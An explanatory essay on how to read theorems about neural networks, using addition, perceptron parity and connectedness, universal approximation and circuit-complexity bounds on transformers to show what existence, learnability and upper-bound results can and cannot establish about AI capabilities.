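# What Theorems About Neural Networks Can Prove About AI Capabilities

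## What a theorem about a neural network says

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants. Nearly every current artificial intelligence (AI) system that handles language is built around one. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved many theorems about which functions such networks can represent, compute and learn. In public debate, people cite some of these theorems as proof that machines will never reach human-level intelligence, and others as proof that nothing in principle prevents this. Whether a theorem supports either conclusion depends on its exact assumptions, which people often leave out when they cite it. Adding two whole numbers is a convenient example for learning to read these theorems, because everyone knows the right answer and researchers have studied in unusual detail how networks add.

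### Networks, transformers and the systems around them

The adjustable constants are the network's *weights*, or parameters. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, sums the products, applies a simple fixed function (often one that turns negative numbers into zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The same layers with different weights compute a different function. *Training* is an automatic search for useful weights. A program runs the network on examples, measures the error of the output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), puts the number of weights in current models as high as the trillions. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, whatever the user types.

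Nearly all large language models use a network design called the *transformer*. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes it in mathematical terms. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words, single characters or groups of digits. Each token becomes a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and the network usually adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers. In the first half of each layer, the *attention* step, the network combines information from different positions. It computes a score for each pair of positions and uses the scores to form a weighted average for each position. In the second half, a small ordinary network transforms each position's vector separately. The transformer produces one token from the final layer's vector at the last position.

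That run, from input text to one next token, is a *forward pass*. To produce more text, the software appends the new token to the input and runs the network again. A model that treats every digit as a token therefore answers "82+78=" in three passes, one each for the 1, the 6 and the 0. The number of layers does not grow with the input, so a pass has the same number of consecutive steps whether the numbers have two digits or two thousand. Real models also have a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens they can process at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example. The transformers in most theorems have no such maximum.

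Two additions change what the system as a whole can do. One is a *chain of thought*, in which the model produces intermediate text before the answer. A teaching notebook from the University of Illinois shows the same sum done with and without one. When answering directly, the model must output 160 at once. With a chain of thought, it first outputs 2+8=10 with a carry of 1, then 8+7+1=16 with another carry, and then 160. Every intermediate token becomes input to later passes, so the model gets more consecutive steps and a place to store partial results. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 98.4% of additions right with its reasoning set to maximal and 76.6% with it set to minimal.

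With *tool use*, the model outputs a command, such as a line of Python code. Software outside the model runs the command and puts the result into the context window. An ordinary processor does the addition, so the network only has to output the right command and copy the result.

### Three questions inside the word "can"

"Can a transformer add two numbers?" is at least three questions, and they have different answers.

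One question is whether some setting of the weights makes the network add correctly, regardless of how anyone would find it. Theorists call this *expressivity*. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) proved that such weights exist for a very small transformer by constructing them. Their network has one layer with two attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), and it adds numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where *d* is the length of the vectors and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With *d* = 37, that comes to 1,022 digits. The input needs a special format in which zeros pad the numbers to equal length, the answer appears in reverse order, and digits of the same place value carry the same position label.

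Another question, called *learnability*, is whether training would find such weights with a feasible amount of data and computation. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public leaderboard for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test problems, with separate rankings for hand-set and trained weights. The smallest hand-set entry has 10 parameters, and the smallest trained entry has 62. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) later trained a network with 57. Success depended heavily on the mix of training problems. With an earlier mix, about one in ten random starting points led to a network that added correctly. After Zarechnev raised the share of problems with long carries and phased them out on a fixed schedule, all three starting points did.

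Chance affects the result of training even when the design is known to be adequate. Zhou, Alon and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits (*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, 2024). In their best run, the model added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy. Ten runs that differed only in their random initial weights all reached perfect accuracy at the lengths in the training data, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely.

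In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) examined both whether suitable weights exist and whether training finds them, using an existing language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. An AI agent added attention heads and neurons to the model, choosing their weights by design instead of training. The agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, yet in all five official sessions with this model, the modified model solved every test problem of up to 30 digits. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on the same practice material reached 91.5% accuracy at 1 to 12 digits, 13.0% at 13 to 20 and 0.0% at 21 to 30. Suitable weights therefore existed, at least for a slightly enlarged version of the model, but this training run did not find them. A different training run might. Cho and colleagues trained small transformers with their special position labels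 on sums of up to 30 digits, and those networks added 200-digit numbers with more than 95% accuracy.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested how finished commercial models behave in use. It gave them 100 random addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Without tools, every model became less accurate as the numbers grew, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025 and now have successors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. Its remaining errors came when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

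Even with a tool, a network must still do some of the work. *To Infinity and Beyond*, a 2025 study, trained a non-transformer network called Mamba on five-digit problems to issue a single calculator command. The network was perfect at five digits but almost always failed on longer numbers, though the calculator could have handled them.

### Reading the assumptions

Most theorems that people cite about AI concern existence, a few concern learnability, and hardly any describe a deployed product. The first thing to check in a theorem is which mathematical object it is about. Cho and colleagues also proved a negative result, that a one-layer transformer with no information about positions cannot add. For example, the inputs "12+34=" and "43+21=" contain the same tokens in a different order and end in the same token. Attention forms a weighted average, and without position information neither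 the weights nor the vectors being averaged depend on order. The network therefore computes the same final vector for both inputs and produces the same first digit. The correct answers are 46 and 64, so at least one output is wrong. Cho and colleagues calculated that any such network can reach at most 6.2% accuracy on three-digit numbers and 0.13% on five-digit numbers.

Someone could truthfully report this as "researchers prove that a transformer cannot add", but if the same network is given position labels, the proof fails at its second step because the two inputs then produce different vectors. Smaller details can matter as much. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that a transformer's theoretical power depends on how many binary digits it keeps for each internal quantity, and on whether that number may grow with input length.

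Next comes the order of "for every" and "there exists". Compare two statements:

- For every length, there is a network that adds numbers of that length.
- There is one network that adds numbers of every length.

The first statement is much weaker, because a large enough network could simply store all the answers. There are only 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros. For ten-digit numbers the network would have to store 10^20 answers, which is wildly impractical but still valid in a proof. The positive theorem of Cho and colleagues is also of the first kind, since a longer sum may require a wider network. But its network is far from a lookup table, because adding 2 to *d* roughly doubles the number of digits it can handle. Theorems that compare transformers with electronic circuits raise the same issue, because a family of circuits has a separate circuit for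 each input length, and theorists usually require one simple rule that generates them all. The order of "for every" and "there is" matters just as much in statements about learning. "There is a task on which every training method fails" is a much more serious claim than "For every training method there is a task on which it fails", which could be true even if excellent methods existed for every task anyone cares about.

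A worst-case theorem is about the hardest input that the definitions allow, which may almost never occur. When adding numbers, the hard inputs are those with long chains of carries, such as 9,999,999,999 + 1, where one carry runs through every column. The networks that the agent wrote for Rivadeneira Quintero have this type of weakness and can fail when the digits in each of five to eight consecutive columns sum to 9. In random numbers, a given column sums to 9 about one time in ten, so a particular run of five such columns has a probability of about one in 100,000. A test of 3,000 random problems, the size used for each session, will probably contain no such run. A perfect score is therefore good evidence about typical sums but does not rule out failure in the worst case. Similarly, a proof that a network fails on some sum would not show how often users would encounter one.

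An *asymptotic* theorem describes what happens as the input grows without limit. Bie and colleagues found that one common error, a wrong carry in a column whose sum is 9 or 10, behaves roughly as if it had the same independent probability *p* in each such column. The chance of avoiding this error in *n* of these columns is then (1 − *p*)^n, which approaches zero as *n* grows, for any *p* above zero. This limit is true but has no practical content by itself, because the chance of success at any given length depends on *p*. Two random 100-digit numbers have about 20 such columns, so the chance of avoiding the error is about 36% if *p* is 5%, and 99.8% if *p* is one in 10,000.

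*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) considers an idealised learner that receives every correct example up to some length *N* and has unlimited time to study them. It proves that, for rules in a small programming language called C-RASP, which corresponds to a certain type of transformer, no method can calculate from the size of a rule an *N* that is always enough to identify it. This holds even at a depth of two layers. Two rules of modest size can agree on all short inputs and first disagree at an enormous length. A formula for *N* would provide a way to decide whether any two rules ever disagree. That would give a general method for solving equations in whole numbers, which mathematicians have proved cannot exist.

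The theorem only excludes a single computable *N* that works for *all* rules of a given size. It does not show that transformers cannot learn to handle longer inputs than they trained on. Particular rules may need only short examples, so the trained networks that went from 30 digits to 200 are consistent with the theorem. For transformers with a fixed number of binary digits per quantity, Yang and colleagues proved that a computable *N* does exist, though in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the rule. The sequel *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) treats C-RASP as too broad a target for this reason and studies the fixed-precision case.

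Finally, many results are *conditional*, meaning that they hold if some unproved conjecture is true. The most common such conjecture is P ≠ NP. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Addition is in P because the school method takes a small amount of work per column. *NP* is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. If the list has 60 large numbers, checking a proposed selection takes a few dozen additions, but finding one may mean searching through more than 10^18 selections. There are cleverer methods, but nobody knows one that is fast for all lists as they get longer.

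This problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. If the numbers on the list are all small, a simple table of reachable totals solves the problem quickly. Some limits on transformers depend on other unproved assumptions, namely separations between classes of circuits and classes of programs.

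### Sorting the sceptical arguments

People who argue that language models have permanent limits often don't specify which kind of limit they mean. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Michael Guerzhoy (2026) uses terms from the theory of computation to sort several well-known arguments of this kind into five types. The table lists each type with a parallel claim about addition.

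| Type | Claim about human-level use of language | Parallel claim about addition |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No computer program can produce it | No program adds all pairs of numbers (false) |
| Intractable | Programs could produce it, but only in an unfeasible amount of time | Every program that adds is hopelessly slow (false) |
| Unlearnable | A fast program exists, but a language model cannot learn it from feasible amounts of data | Training never finds weights that add (false for the lengths tested) |
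| Not representable | No setting of a language model's weights produces it | No weights make this network add (true for one layer without positions) |
| Category error | It is not a computational process at all | Real adding is something other than computation (no test could settle it) |

For the first two types, Guerzhoy separates the firm version ("is uncomputable"), which requires a proof, from the hedged one ("may be uncomputable"), which is a conjecture. Taken directly, the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems is an uncomputability argument, but it often turns out to be a category-error argument. The philosopher Jerry Fodor makes a hedged intractability argument when he says that a mind must keep track of which facts are relevant, a problem that is intractable in general.

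Guerzhoy takes the phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, to suggest a comparison with *n-gram* models, which choose each word based only on the few words before it. An n-gram model provably cannot add arbitrary numbers, because some of the digits it needs fall outside those few words. This is a limit on what the model can represent, and language models would share it if they were n-gram models. They are not, so the proof does not apply to them.

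Guerzhoy's main finding is that a surprising number of these arguments are about learnability, even when they sound like stronger claims. One example is the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. Another is Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument that GPT-2 could not complete the prompt "Three plus five equals" and, they thought, neither could any model trained on text alone. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim about what such models can learn from text, and notes that the success of the next model, GPT-3, may have refuted it.

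The finding partly reflects a rule that Guerzhoy adopts at the start. When a critic claims that language models do not contain some mechanism, he treats this by default as a claim about learnability, because general theorems suggest that large enough networks can represent almost any mechanism. A critic who meant that today's transformers cannot represent it would disagree with this classification. The distinction is still useful because it determines what evidence would count. One hand-built network can refute a claim that something cannot be represented, as in the addition example, while a claim about learnability requires an analysis of data and training. Guerzhoy concludes that even the arguments that can be stated precisely are far from proven, usually because the science of human cognition is too undeveloped to state the premise or because worst-case results do not settle the average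 case.

### What each kind of theorem can refute

An *upper bound* is a proof that every system of a certain kind fails at certain tasks, however large the system and however good its training. The proof about one-layer networks without positions is an upper bound, so no future training method will overcome the limit it establishes, but it does not apply to a network with position labels. Similarly, a bound on a single forward pass does not automatically apply to a model that produces a chain of thought, nor does a bound on the network automatically apply to a system that can run code. An upper bound also does not show which tasks a system can do. If every function that a transformer computes belongs to some class, it does not follow that a transformer can compute every function in that class.

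An existence proof shows that at least one system of a certain kind succeeds, so it refutes only the claim that none can. For example, the construction published by Cho and colleagues refuted the claim that a one-layer transformer cannot represent the addition of thousand-digit numbers. It gave no reason to expect GPT-5 to add such numbers reliably, and GPT-5's errors are no evidence against it. Similarly, one working network in an experiment proves that suitable weights exist, but a network that fails shows only that its own weights are unsuitable.

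Drawing a conclusion about human-level AI from an upper bound requires two further premises. The systems in question must be of the kind the theorem models, and human-level ability must require the excluded task, on the inputs and at the lengths where the exclusion applies. The second premise is easy to overlook. Few people can add two 100-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody concludes that they lack human-level intelligence. An existence proof requires at least as much further argument, because someone still has to show that training finds the weights and that the trained system behaves accordingly.

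## Perceptrons and universal approximation

People cited theorems about neural networks as evidence for and against machine intelligence long before language models existed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on an early kind of network, and many readers concluded that neural networks were not worth pursuing. In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with one *hidden layer* (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function. That result encouraged the belief that neural networks can learn anything. The theorems are all correct and compatible with one another.

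### The perceptron and its order

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that learns to classify pictures. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark 1 version. Its "retina" was a 20 × 20 grid of input units. Each of its 512 intermediate units received signals from at most 40 of these input units. Eight output units each computed a weighted sum of the intermediate signals and compared it with a threshold. Training changed only the weights in these sums.

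If suitable weights existed, Rosenblatt's training procedure was certain to find them eventually. As Minsky and Papert (1967) pointed out in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, this made it important to know when such weights exist, and the large literature on perceptrons had almost nothing on the subject. They treated a picture as a set *X* of black points on a retina. Their perceptron has a collection of partial functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each of which looks at some of the points and outputs 0 or 1. The machine answers "yes" exactly when

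α₁φ₁(*X*) + α₂φ₂(*X*) + … > θ,

where the weights α and the threshold θ can be any numbers. With no further restriction this machine could detect any property at all, because one φ could look at the whole picture and output the answer. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how much each φ can see. The *order* of a property is the smallest number *k* for which some perceptron detects the property although each φ looks at no more than *k* points.

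The machine can compute whether more than half the points are black by adding up single points, so this property has order 1. Convexity has order at most 3. For each pair of points, one φ checks whether both are black and the point midway between them is white. The figure is convex if no pair meets this condition.

### Parity and connectedness

*Parity* is the question of whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. With two inputs *x* and *y*, the answer is yes for (1,0) and (0,1) and no for (0,0) and (1,1). Programmers call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. A perceptron of order 1 would have to compute it as α*x* + β*y* > θ, which leads to four requirements:

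- (0,0) must give no, so 0 ≤ θ.
- (1,0) must give yes, so α > θ.
- (0,1) must give yes, so β > θ.
- (1,1) must give no, so α + β ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third lines gives α + β > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so α + β > θ, which contradicts the last line.

Minsky and Papert proved that parity on *n* points has order *n*, so at least one φ must depend on every point in the retina. They first showed that simple detectors, which output 1 when every point in some group is black, can replace the φs without raising the order. Rearranging the points does not change parity, so the machine still computes parity if its weights are averaged over all rearrangements. All detectors for groups of the same size then have the same weight. If *m* points are black, the number of active detectors for groups of size *j* is the number of ways to choose *j* points from *m*, which is a polynomial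 in *m* of degree *j*. The weighted sum is therefore a polynomial in *m* whose degree is at most the order of the machine. This polynomial must cross the threshold *n* times as *m* goes from 0 to *n*, so its degree is at least *n*.

The theorem applies directly to the Mark 1, whose intermediate units each received input from at most 40 points. No weights could therefore have made the machine compute parity on its 400-point retina. The theorem does not rule out XOR on two chosen points, because a unit connected to both avoids the contradiction above.

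Allowing larger groups does not make parity practical either. For the weighted sum to differ by a margin of 2 between odd and even pictures, the weight on the detector for all *n* points must exceed 2^*n* in size. For 20 points that is over a million, and Minsky and Papert noted that the machine would have to be shown the all-black picture at least that many times to learn this one weight. The guarantee that training eventually succeeds is therefore of little use here.

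Their other main theorem concerns *connectedness*, or whether a figure is in one piece. Its order grows without limit as the retina gets larger, at least as fast as the square root of the number of points. Olazaran retells a simpler argument from the 1969 book, for machines in which each φ depends only on a small circular area. The argument starts with a long figure in two pieces. A change at either end alone joins the pieces, but changes at both ends leave the figure in two pieces. To classify these figures correctly, the machine needs each change alone to raise the weighted sum above the threshold. No φ depends on both ends, so the two increases add up, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, with the two ends in place of the two inputs.

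An ordinary step-by-step program avoids this difficulty. It can compute parity by going through the points and remembering one bit. For connectedness, Minsky and Papert described a program that traces the figure's edges and remembers only two positions, which take about 40 bits for a picture with a million points.

### From one layer to all neural networks

Minsky and Papert knew that adding layers changes what a network can compute. Their 1967 paper includes a two-layer machine that computes parity on *n* points with *n* hidden units. The first unit is active if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on, and the output unit adds their signals with alternating signs. With three black points the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. This is consistent with the parity theorem because every hidden unit receives input from the whole retina. A deeper network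 can compute parity with no unit receiving more than three signals. It takes the XOR of the points in pairs, then the XOR of the results in pairs, and so on, which requires nine rounds for 400 points.

The paper also states that two-layer machines can compute every yes-or-no function of a finite picture, although most functions would take too many units to be practical. It conjectures that deciding whether a figure is connected would take an enormous number of units.

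Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) presents perceptrons as the simplest learning machines and studies them for more general insights into parallel computation and learning. The book discusses networks with more layers in a short passage, which Olazaran quotes in full. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these networks, and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". This judgement is a conjecture that no theorem in the book implies.

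Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach had failed. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, acknowledged this reading but wrote that the book had shown "something much less". He also admitted that the research was driven partly by some hostility and by a wish to keep money and effort from going into misleading applications. In 1981, Minsky had told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book, and that it "put a stop to those".

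The dates make it doubtful that the book did so much by itself. According to Olazaran, two of the three main American groups had left the field before 1969. Bernard Widrow had moved to signal processing, and researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to robotics after their neural network funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, but a former official of the Office of Naval Research, his main sponsor, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. Nobody had a good method for training several layers, either. Olazaran calls the book the "last push", but adds that its main arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so Minsky and Papert may have somewhat influenced the earlier departures too.

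In a 1996 article, Olazaran attributes the sweeping interpretation of the proofs to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules and symbols. He assumes that scientific disputes end through social processes, which may lead him to underrate the technical obstacles, but the order of events does not depend on that assumption.

In the 1980s researchers began training hidden layers with *backpropagation*, a method that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Papert discusses one network of that period that learned XOR in 2,232 training cycles, and asks whether people should be impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. Its success did not refute *Perceptrons*, because nearly all of the book's theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, and a new way of finding weights cannot affect those theorems. A blog commenter with the username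 "marvin minsky" makes this point.

A multilayer network without loops can recognise connectedness with far fewer layers than the retina has points. The same commenter suggests that it needs about as many, while admitting to having no decent proof. The network can first compute which pairs of black points are neighbours, then which pairs have a path of two steps between them, then four, then eight. Each doubling takes two layers, and 14 doublings cover every possible path on a retina of 10,000 points. The simplest version needs about a trillion units per doubling, which is impractical, but that number grows as the cube of the number of points, not exponentially.

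There was also an early objection to the choice of tasks. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an even or odd number of dots, and that it is virtually impossible to tell by eye which of the two patterns on the book's cover is connected. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so a machine that failed at these tasks was no worse than its model. The reply does not excuse every failure, since people can solve both problems by counting or by tracing a line with a finger. It does mean that "neural networks cannot reach human ability" would not have followed from the theorems even if they had covered every network that works in a single glance. (Parity has since become a standard test for transformers, which a later section takes up.)

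### What universal approximation guarantees

The universal approximation theorem is an existence proof. In one version, for any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded box in *d*-dimensional space and any error ε greater than zero, there is a network with *d* inputs, one hidden layer and a finite number of units whose output differs from *f* by less than ε at every point of the box. Cybenko proved this in 1989 for units with a continuous S-shaped response. Moshe Leshno and colleagues later extended it to essentially any response that is not a polynomial, including the common one that turns negative numbers into zero.

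The function *x*² on the interval from 0 to 1 shows how such a network can work. Write r(*z*) for the response that replaces negative numbers with zero, and take the ten-unit network

0.1·r(*x*) + 0.2·r(*x* − 0.1) + 0.2·r(*x* − 0.2) + … + 0.2·r(*x* − 0.9).

Between 0 and 0.1 only the first unit is active, and the output is a straight line with slope 0.1. At 0.1 the second unit switches on and the slope rises to 0.3, at 0.2 it rises to 0.5, and so on up to 1.9. The ten straight segments meet the curve at every multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. The error is largest halfway between these points. At *x* = 0.05, for example, the network gives 0.005 and the true value is 0.0025, an error of 0.0025. With *n* segments the maximum error is 1/(4*n*²), so a hundred units reduce it to 0.000025.

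The same method works for any continuous function of one variable on a bounded interval, because such a function changes by less than any chosen amount over short enough steps.

The theorem does not cover inputs outside the box. Beyond *x* = 1 the network continues its last segment, and at *x* = 10 it gives 1 + 1.9 × 9 = 18.1, where the true value is 100. Adding units inside the interval hardly helps. A hundred units give 18.91, and any larger number still gives less than 19. A network built for the interval from 0 to 10 would also fail further out. A finite network of this kind has a finite number of bends, so it ends in a straight line, while *x*² keeps curving upwards.

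The theorem also sets no limit on the number of units. Dividing each of *d* input axes into ten intervals makes 10^*d* cells. With 100 inputs, a network that treats every cell separately would need more units than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (Wei, Chen and Ma, 2022) notes that the classical results require a hidden layer that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Some functions have enough structure to avoid this exponential growth. The sum of the squares of 100 inputs, for instance, needs only 100 units per input, or 10,000 in all, for a total error of at most 0.0025. Wei and colleagues also cite a proof by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir that some functions need exponentially many units with one hidden layer but only a moderate number with two.

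### From "exists" to "learns"

The theorem proves that a suitable network exists. The slogan that neural networks can learn anything adds the claim that training will find it. Whoever built the ten-unit network for *x*² already knew the function and used its exact values to choose the weights, but a training program has only a finite set of examples. Universality is then as much a difficulty as a help, because the theorem guarantees that some networks fit every example and follow *x*² between them, and that others fit the examples equally well but give absurd values between them. Whether training leads to the first kind depends on the data and the training method, neither of which appears in the theorem.

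Wei and colleagues proposed a stricter definition to close part of this gap. Under it, the network that best fits a finite random sample, by some suitable measure of fit, must also approximate the target function on new inputs from the same source. They proved that ordinary networks meet this standard for functions that a small logic circuit can compute. The number of examples needed grows only as a power of the circuit's size and hardly depends on the network's size. This result is much closer to a theorem about learning, but it assumes that someone can find the best-fitting network, and the measure of fit used in the proof is computationally intractable to optimise. According to the paper, the rigorous analysis of training remains unresolved even for simple two-layer networks.

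Because of universal approximation, Guerzhoy treats a claim about a missing mechanism as, by default, a claim about learnability. He applies this rule to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argued in 2018 that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions (what would happen if someone acted on the world) and that systems which learn only from observed data cannot do this. Guerzhoy replies that Pearl gives no reason to think a language model could not represent the necessary mechanism.

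That reply is sound against a claim that no network of any size could do it, but weaker against a claim about networks that anyone could build. As with the stored table of sums, some enormous network could hold a sensible answer to every short text, and another could hold random answers, so the theorem does not show which abilities fit into a network with a trillion weights. Guerzhoy himself mentions a broader reading of Minsky and Papert, in which their concern was that even networks with several layers could not represent complex functions at a feasible size. Universal approximation does not refute that claim, because the theorem allows as many units as the function requires.

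## Limits on a single pass through a transformer

A transformer has the same number of layers for every input, and theorists have used this to prove upper bounds on what a single forward pass can compute. In January 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* connected some of these bounds with errors that GPT-4 made in multiplication and logic puzzles. The bounds are correct but do not explain those errors.

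### Circuits and depth

Most of the bounds come from the theory of *circuits*. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates that work on zeros and ones. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence.

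Theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length *n*, and ask how the circuits' size and depth grow with *n*. In the three classes below, circuit size can grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

| Class | Depth | Gates | Problems it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | Fixed | The same, plus majority gates | Parity, sorting, multiplication, division |
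| NC1 | Grows as log *n* | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | Evaluating a logical formula |

A majority gate outputs 1 if at least half its inputs are 1. With extra constant inputs it can test for any other threshold, so it can act as a perceptron's output unit with equal weights. Minsky and Papert's two-layer machine for parity is in effect a TC0 circuit. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, but no one knows whether NC1 contains anything more, and many claims about transformers depend on the answer.

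### Why a forward pass fits inside TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and *logarithmic precision*. Logarithmic precision means that every vector inside the network fits into *c* · log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens and *c* is a constant. A vector of this size can store a few positions in the text but not the whole text.

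The proof relies on lookup tables. A function of *c* · log *n* bits has only 2^(*c* log *n*) = *n*^*c* possible inputs. A circuit can recognise each input with its own AND gate and compute each output bit with an OR gate, wired to the AND gates of the inputs for which that bit is 1. With the NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3 and size polynomial in *n*. Any operation on one or two vectors therefore needs only three levels of gates, however complicated it is.

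With such tables, the simulation of one transformer layer takes five steps:

1. For every pair of positions, a table gives the attention score. All pairs work in parallel, so the depth is 3.
2. For every position, a circuit adds up the *n* scores. A table cannot do this, because *n* scores together have at least *n* bits and the table would need 2^*n* rows or more. Majority gates can add *n* numbers in some fixed depth *s*.
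3. For every pair, another table divides the score by the total and multiplies the result by the vector at the other position (depth 3).
4. A circuit adds the *n* weighted vectors (depth *s*).
5. A table does the work of the layer's second half, which treats each position separately (depth 3).

One layer thus needs 9 + 2*s* levels of gates. Turning the tokens into vectors takes three more levels, so a transformer with *L* layers needs depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*L*. This depth does not depend on the input length *n*, so the circuit belongs to TC0.

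Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a single program, whose memory grows only as log *n*, can print the circuit for any input length *n*. If no such program were required, a circuit family could have the right answers built in separately for each length, which would let it solve even problems that no program can solve.

Logarithmic precision keeps the tables small enough, and the fixed number of layers keeps the depth constant. Merrill and Sabharwal state that the proof does not cover a chain of thought, because it also assumes that the computation ends after one pass. They add that the limits are asymptotic, so when *n* is small, a transformer may easily solve a problem that the limits rule out for large *n*. They also speculate that any design parallel enough to train at massive scale will have similar limits.

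### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. The input is a list of swaps, each exchanging the cups in two positions, and the question is whether every cup ends where it started. For the list 1↔2, 2↔3, 1↔2, 2↔3, the row changes from ABCDE to BACDE, BCADE, CBADE and finally CABDE, so the answer is no. A person can handle a list of any length by remembering only which of the 120 possible arrangements the cups are currently in, but this takes one step per swap.

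A parallel machine can be faster by combining neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combining neighbouring rearrangements, and so on, so that 1,024 swaps take ten rounds. Each round needs only a few levels of small gates, which places the problem in NC1. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and nobody knows a method with fixed depth.

In 1989 David Barrington proved that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, because swaps can imitate logic gates. The four swaps above act as an AND gate if 1↔2 happens only when a bit *x* is 1, and 2↔3 only when a bit *y* is 1. If only *x* is 1, the first two cups swap twice and return to their places. If only *y* is 1, the second and third cups do the same. If both bits are 1, the row ends as CABDE. The cups therefore end up displaced exactly when *x* AND *y* is true.

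One can imitate a deeper circuit by nesting this trick, using lists of swaps in place of single swaps. With three or four cups, the nesting fails after a few levels because the rearrangements it produces begin to cancel out. Five is the smallest number of cups that allows the nesting to continue indefinitely. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes a list of about a million operations. For circuits of logarithmic depth, the list's length grows only as a power of *n*.

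The problem is therefore *NC1-complete*: a TC0 solution for it would yield a TC0 solution for everything in NC1. The argument against transformers then has three premises:

- TC0 circuits can simulate a single pass of any transformer with logarithmic precision (proved).
- If TC0 circuits could track five cups through lists of every length, TC0 would equal NC1 (proved).
- TC0 does not equal NC1 (unproved).

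Together they imply that no transformer can track five cups through lists of every length in a single pass. This conclusion doesn't follow without the third premise, that TC0 ≠ NC1. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2024), a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, therefore says that transformers "probably" cannot recognise this pattern, and describes the premise as widely believed. The premise was still unproven in August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. P contains NC1, so a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would also have shown that TC0 ≠ P.

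Statements of this kind now need a date, because old open questions in this field can close quickly. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. This result does not by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

A widely believed conjecture can also turn out to be false. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Theorists had relied since 1999 on this hypothesis, which holds that a certain standard logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's new algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. A conjecture about asymptotic behaviour can therefore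 be false without any practical effect.

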